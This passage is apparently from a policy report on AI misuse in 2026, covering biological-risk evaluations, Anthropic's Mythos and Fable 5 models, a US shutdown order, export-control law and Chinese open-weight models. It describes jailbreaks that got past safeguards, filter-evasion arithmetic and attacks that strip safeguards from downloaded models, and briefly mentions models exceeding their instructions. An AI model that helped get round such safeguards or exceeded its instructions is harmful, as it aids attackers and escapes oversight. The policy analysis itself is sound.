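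Assuming the worst is sensible when the possible harm is so large, but a government should read the CB-1 label as a precaution. The label also offers protection only when the safeguards that go with it are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in such safeguards.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts' judgment. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it worthless. No expert gave the top rating, for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The panels were so small and divided that adding or removing one reviewer could change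 the results. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, because it had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It found that Opus 5.5 shared several of these weaknesses.

In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on one of two scientific problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings also rest on estimates of how people would have done without AI, whereas Hong and colleagues measured this with a comparison group.

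Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic never says what score would have counted as reaching it. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is too small to reach the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he doubts that such tests would reveal the resulting jump in capability in advance.

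This is a serious problem because the exercises test a model together with whatever techniques the participants know. If a user later finds a reliable way to catch the model's errors, the same model becomes more dangerous without any change that a new round of testing would pick up. The developer of a closed model can respond by tightening its filters, but it would be too late to do that for an open-weight model of the same ability.

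A model can also be dangerous without reaching CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, put the model under the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) confirms that the company changed the threshold's definition this year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Yet a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. A government told only that a model "did not reach CB-2" could easily miss that risk.

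### Does hands-on skill limit attackers more than information?

Some skills, which researchers call tacit knowledge, are hard to learn from text. An experienced biologist can tell when a dish of cells looks unhealthy, and keeps it free of contamination by habit. People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger of biological attacks argue that a lack of such skill limits attackers more than a lack of information does, and that a group also needs money, premises, patience and members who can work together in secret.

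Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a well-resourced group that failed to make effective biological weapons. The cult had more money than most terrorist groups, its own laboratories and members with university training in biology and chemistry. In the early 1990s it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released material several times without any known deaths. The anthrax it sprayed from a building in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. Its chemical program did produce the sarin for the subway attack, but only after years of work and great expense. If such a group failed at biology, a lone novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

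However, some of Aum's failures may have come from a lack of knowledge. It is uncertain whether the cult's members understood that their anthrax was harmless. If they did not, a competent adviser could have told them, and advice is what AI models provide best. The cult's record shows that trained people with money can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do with a patient expert to consult.

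The Boston trial also fits poorly with the argument about tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive should depend on such knowledge, and Hong and colleagues expected it to be hard. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. Far fewer people succeeded at the DNA task, which also required working out the right sequences and materials, and the models' mistakes held people back there. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work still teaches things that text does not.

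If automated laboratories that accept instructions from software become common, an attacker will also need less hands-on practice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated test, with harmless organisms, of how much of a laboratory project OpenAI's model could carry out alone. A simulation leaves out contamination, broken equipment and late deliveries, so a good result would not show that the model could do the same in a real laboratory.

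The organizational half of the argument is stronger. Neither trial required anyone to obtain dangerous material, set up a laboratory or keep a plot secret, and AI can do only part of that work. Suppliers may also refuse an order, for example after screening a request for synthetic DNA. AI could still reduce the number of people a group needs, as it did for the extortionist who used Claude Code, and so make the group harder to detect.

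### Who gains most

The evidence suggests that people with some training gain more real ability than novices. In one of Anthropic's exercises, teams of biologists, helped by AI specialists, planned a defense against a crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease experts. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. All the biologists had doctorates, so they could probably follow and question what the model told them. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward.

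Trained people also start with a better chance of success, so the same relative improvement adds more danger. In a made-up example, 10,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding at a harmful project, and 100 trained people each have a 1 in 20 chance. On average, one novice and five trained people succeed. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds one successful novice and five successful trained people. If it multiplied only the novices' chances by ten, it would add nine successful novices, making novices the larger concern. For a typical laboratory task, the models of mid-2025 probably multiplied novices' chance of success by no more than about 2.6, but there is no comparable figure for the models of late 2026.

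At least one reported case suggests that the concern about trained people is practical. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It is unclear from this wording what the scientists intended, since disease research and weapons work can look much alike. A scientist at a respectable institution would pass most identity checks, so a government worried about this group needs developers to monitor use and laboratories to supervise their own staff.

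Organized groups may gain as much from AI as trained individuals, or more, because they can pay for equipment and combine a model's advice with several people's skills. But there are fewer of them, and they leave more for the police to find. AI is therefore most likely to enable a trained individual, or a small group that includes one, to carry out harm they already intend. The evidence for this comes mostly from planning exercises, so a government could test it by repeating the Boston trial with current models and adding a second set of participants who already have laboratory experience.

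## Claude Mythos: one government's control of a closed model

Anthropic banned the extortionist who used Claude Code, but only after the break-ins. In April 2026 the company tried to act before an attack. It announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the following months Anthropic and the US government tried most of the controls that a closed model allows, from filters to a complete shutdown. Their experience gives a fair idea of what one country can do about misuse alone.

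### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

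Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could fix such flaws. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

The plan was to repair software before criminals had a model that could find the same flaws. Someone has to confirm each flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. In the meantime Anthropic kept the details secret. For many flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the details in April.

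Like other ways of protecting the target, a head start for defenders works whoever the attacker is. However, attackers can also learn from a fix by comparing the old code with the new, and then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. An organization that takes months to update may be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw. The head start is also temporary. Anthropic expected that other developers, perhaps less careful ones, would soon have models with similar abilities.

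### Vetted users and filtered users

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to the Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Claude Fable 5, which has many more, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

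Vetted access keeps the less restricted version away from attackers because a ransomware gang can't easily pose as JPMorganChase, and a few dozen customers are easier to watch than millions. But a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key can still get in, and a small program leaves out most security professionals. Anthropic later widened the program. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, with looser filters for those who qualify. Admitting each new group helps more defenders but also gives criminals another kind of customer to impersonate.

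Everyone else got Fable 5, whose safeguards work in sequence. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate classifiers then screen requests and answers about hacking, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flags one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so its staff can look for patterns of misuse.

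Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the hacking classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests. For example, a student might ask why a program crashes when someone types a very long name. The question is probably homework, but the same crash can be a way into a computer. If the classifiers block such borderline questions too, a user who finds a way around them (a "jailbreak") may gain only help with homework. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. It says nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but it expects someone eventually will.

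The filter and the later monitoring depend on each other. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts at some harmful task and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But a hundred suspicious requests from one account should stand out, and the developer can close the account before the attacker succeeds. An attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts, for instance through a reseller, is harder to notice.

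Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff also spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Government testers usefully supplement a company's own checks because they may know secret attack methods and don't lose money if a release is delayed. But they have only a few weeks, whereas the public can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and in this case problems emerged within three days of the release.

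### The order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on the evening of Friday, June 12, not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

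In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give misuse by criminals or terrorists as a reason, and a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to stopping them. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule exactly, an American fraudster would have kept access while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it. The order stopped non-state attackers from using the two models only because it led Anthropic to stop everyone from using them.

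The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the bypass was serious. According to the administration, Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to take them seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. When it tested other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

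Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to test, and the government has not published evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials may have had secret information. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared these models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, and a government that takes them as seriously as he does could reasonably prefer to shut one down first and investigate later. On the public evidence, though, the order withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users because of something a criminal could already do with other models.

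Nobody had agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be before a government steps in, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are helping to draft the scale. A shared scale would make a repeat of June less likely, but the companies writing it could have their own products taken off the market because of a high score.

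The order also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Nothing in the public record shows that this dispute influenced the June decision, but outsiders could not rule it out because Lutnick gave Anthropic no technical evidence in writing.

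### What came back, and for whom

The Commerce Department and Anthropic gave consistent accounts of how the ban ended. Their statements are more precise than the news reports, which varied and in some cases described a return of both models to everyone. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that there were more than 100, and Anthropic described them as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under control until June 30, when Lutnick wrote in a second letter that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

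| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with other partners still waiting |

Anthropic added a note on July 1 that access to both models was "now restored." The general public never had access to Mythos 5, so for that model the note can't refer to public access. On June 30 the company was still "coordinating with the government" about the remaining American and foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a license to serve them. The government therefore kept a say over who used Mythos 5 after its legal order had ended.

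It also attached conditions, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

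### A voluntary system

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order meant to settle how the government deals with such models. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model." Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

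A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The partners then get the model before the public does, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is the only part of the order aimed directly at criminals.

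All the access provisions are voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading them as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." On June 26, however, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

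Critics across the political spectrum call this de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 release that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October the legal publication Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The critics reason that OpenAI was free to refuse, but had watched Anthropic lose its best products two weeks earlier.

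The administration answers that it wants to work with developers without the "overly burdensome regulation" that Trump rejects in the order's first paragraph. It also has a reasonable legal defense, because section 3(c) limits only section 3 and another clause preserves every department's existing powers. Lutnick used one of those powers, so he did not violate the order.

The critics are right about the effect, because a company that expects a ban if it declines a request will treat the request as a requirement. But an ordinary licensing system would also have published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, and this one has none that the public can see. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On September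 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish it. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Keeping secret what the government tests for has some use, because attackers would like to know it. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, since developers need to know the procedure and criminals could not exploit it.

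### Is using a model an "export"?

The legal authority behind the requests may be weaker than it looked in June. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that Trump could not have created mandatory licensing by executive order, because that would require an act of Congress or an existing law. Lutnick relied on an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export.

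Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law covers what he did. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. The department has long treated cloud computing, in which customers similarly use someone else's machines, as a service outside these rules.

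Commerce could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can copy its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay considers this argument weak because a programmer can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay adds that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

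The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. If a court accepted these arguments, the government could probably still stop a developer from sending weights abroad, but it would lose its quickest way of cutting off access. Congress could replace that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals to set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Anthropic says it also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process with a basis in law.

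### The White House Accord

Meanwhile the administration has obtained more promises from companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (meaning AI). They committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but gave no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which followed on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

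Audits could help prevent misuse by catching safeguards that a company has forgotten to switch on, such as the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters. They are less likely to catch a bypass like Amazon's, because an audit checks whether a company does what it promised. The accord also partly concerns risks other than misuse. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems, which can happen when a model exceeds its instructions and no user means any harm.

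### Who is left out

All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named have their headquarters in the United States. Some of the unnamed partners are foreign, and they were among those still waiting at the end of June. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber defenses of American allies. The attackers of the following autumn mostly used cheap models that the shutdown did not affect. The order therefore deprived defenders in many countries of a good tool for 18 days but did little to hinder the criminals they faced.

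Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. In a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators warned that customers will avoid relying on American models if they can lose access without notice, which creates an opening for cheap Chinese systems. That shift would matter for misuse as well as for trade, because American filters, monitoring and bans would not reach users who moved to foreign models.

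Chinese organizations still benefit when Glasswing repairs software used worldwide, such as Linux, but they get no help with programs made and used mainly in China. Anthropic had a reason to keep the model from them, since its announcement lists China among the states that attack other countries' infrastructure, and an intelligence agency could use the model to find flaws as well as a defender could. But criminals often attack through hijacked computers in other countries, so a weakly defended network in China is a problem for American companies too. In the announcement, Anthropic also calls for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and a Chinese official who read that would have little reason to see Glasswing as a shared defense against criminals.

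The controls also depend on developers' cooperation. The NSA can designate a covered frontier model only if it learns about the model, and a developer that never volunteers its model may not hear from the government until after release. The large American companies have good reasons to cooperate, including government contracts and the memory of June 12, but a small company with little to lose might not.

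American controls don't cover comparable models that foreign companies train abroad. Lutnick could require a license for Fable 5 because an American company runs it, but he had no such power over Kimi K2.7. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi could reproduce the attack demonstration that had alarmed his department. The shutdown therefore didn't deny attackers that particular capability, though the result doesn't show that Kimi could do everything Mythos could.

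## Chinese open-weight models: where one country's controls stop

On August 28, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. In June, the US government had cut off every user's access to Claude Fable 5 in one evening, because all of them reached it through Anthropic. Neither a government nor Z.ai can do the same with GLM-5.3, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without going through Z.ai.

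### What a developer gives up

Most safeguards on a closed model run on the developer's computers, which receive every request. Someone who downloads a model runs it elsewhere, so the developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this loss is permanent. The developer can't repair a weak safeguard in copies people already have, and it can't withdraw the model. Refusal training is part of the weights, but people who download them can often remove it easily.

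A license can forbid harmful uses but is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited. It also cites research showing that users sometimes accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it for their own work.

The largest open models are too big for a laptop. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, which Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls a brutal hardware hurdle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Most attackers would therefore have to rent computing power or use a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can watch for misuse and ban people, but a banned attacker can use the same model through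 another host. Price is not much of an obstacle either. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How far behind the open models are

How much this matters depends on what the downloaded models can do. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind the United States.

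*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had the same score on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open model 29 days later, on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

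The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. It scored at the level of Fable 5 less than six months after the government had that model shut down. The index measures general ability, not hacking in particular, so Ergo may be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered Fable 5.

The lag in hacking seems to be longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed like closed models four to seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar lag for GLM-5.3.

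| Measured by | What | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so the lag behind the strongest models in existence is probably longer.

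### What the testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several evaluations of Chinese models. These models have improved quickly on the ExploitBench test, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code and scores how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and Kimi K3 32%. A month later, Z.ai announced a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. In the July assessment, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

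The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on an attack against a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected organizations.

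According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused to develop an attack when the request mentioned no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how much the model would add to a user's abilities.

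The security company Irregular has since found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

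Chinese institutions also publish evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested Chinese and foreign models. It found that none had crossed the laboratory's "red lines" for intolerable risk, but it could not rule out that most had reached the early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now more than a year old, and GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking than any model available at the time.

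### The weakest link

An attacker can compare all these models and use whichever has the weakest safeguards. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem with a round island where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so raising any other dike is wasted effort.

Safety arbitrage works the same way. In a made-up example, four developers each block 99% of harmful requests and a fifth blocks 40%. The average block rate is 87.2%, but an attacker can choose the fifth developer and succeed 60% of the time.

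| Change | Average blocked | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 60% |
| The four improve from 99% to 99.9% | 87.9% | 60% |
| The fifth improves from 40% to 80% | 95.2% | 20% |

These rates are for a single request. At 20% per request, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, and nobody monitors a downloaded copy for failed attempts. If the attacker removes the safeguards, the fifth developer's 80% refusal rate falls to zero. A developer of open models therefore needs protections that still work after the model is downloaded, which is much harder than training a model to refuse more often.

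Real differences between models may be even larger than those in the example. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but the result fits what CAISI found about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

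*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. If six of them adopted strict safeguards, attackers could still turn to the seventh, or to an American open-weight model.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems because a resident who builds a low dike gets flooded along with everyone else, and so has good reason to build it higher. AI developers have less reason to strengthen their safeguards. If a criminal uses GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital in Argentina, the hospital suffers the harm, while Z.ai keeps whatever it gained from the release.

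### Why safeguards on the strongest models still buy time

The example above treats all five models as equally dangerous, but the least protected model is usually a weaker one. Suppose that an attack succeeds 30% of the time with full help from a frontier model and 10% of the time with full help from an older open model. If the frontier model blocks 99% of harmful requests and the open model blocks 40%, an attacker who makes one request has a 0.3% chance of success with the frontier model and a 6% chance with the open one, and so will choose the open one. If the frontier developers dropped their safeguards, the attacker would instead choose a frontier model and succeed 30% of the time.

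Strong safeguards at the frontier cut the attacker's chances to a fifth of what they would otherwise be, although raising the frontier developers' rate from 99% to 99.9% would achieve nothing here. This protection lasts only until open models are as capable as today's frontier model. The attacker's chance then rises to 18%, unless defenders have used the time to make attacks harder.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders on April 7, 143 days before GLM-5.3 became available for download. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models similar because both can build complete attacks on their own. They say that Anthropic's partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The real head start may have been longer. Counting Barry's six-to-seven-month lag back from GLM-5.3's release would put GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed models of early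 2026, which came before Mythos Preview.

Defenders had little head start against some crimes. The criminals of autumn 2026 mostly used cheap models well behind the frontier, because breaking into badly maintained networks doesn't require anything better. Delaying access to models is worth more where only the strongest would help, which may be true of developing new biological weapons.

### China's own controls

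The Chinese government is best placed to influence Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 2023, are binding on companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds a customer using its service to break the law must restrict or cut off the customer and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, a service should refuse at least 95% of a list of test questions that warrant refusal.

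Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that these measures cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities. Because the measures regulate services, they have limited reach over downloaded models. Z.ai can find and close the account of a fraudster in Shanghai who uses its chatbot. But if the fraudster is in Lagos and runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, the measures don't apply because nobody is offering a service to the Chinese public, and Z.ai would probably never hear about the fraud.

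China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses misuse more directly. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the revised version discusses how flaws in an open model pass to everything others build on it. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalties under it for ignoring it.

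China could do more before a release than after one. It could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to withhold the weights of any that failed. It would have to get each decision right the first time, because revoking a company's permission to run a service doesn't remove the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

China also has reasons not to restrict open models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that almost all of China's models are open and that it relies on them to spread its technology at home and abroad. They expect China would see American pressure to restrict these models as a "backdoor way" to hold back a competitor.

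The United States has some influence over how Chinese models spread, because many people download them from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). The US government could order the company to remove GLM-5.3, but people who already had the model would keep it and could share it through other sites, including Chinese ones. Law-abiding users, such as companies checking their own software, would be the most likely to lose access.

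### The dispute over distillation

American officials argue that Chinese developers caught up partly by copying. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China denied the accusation.

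Distilling a model means sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The disagreement is therefore about both what Chinese companies did and whether it would be wrong.

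The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily settle this because only the developers know what they trained their models on.

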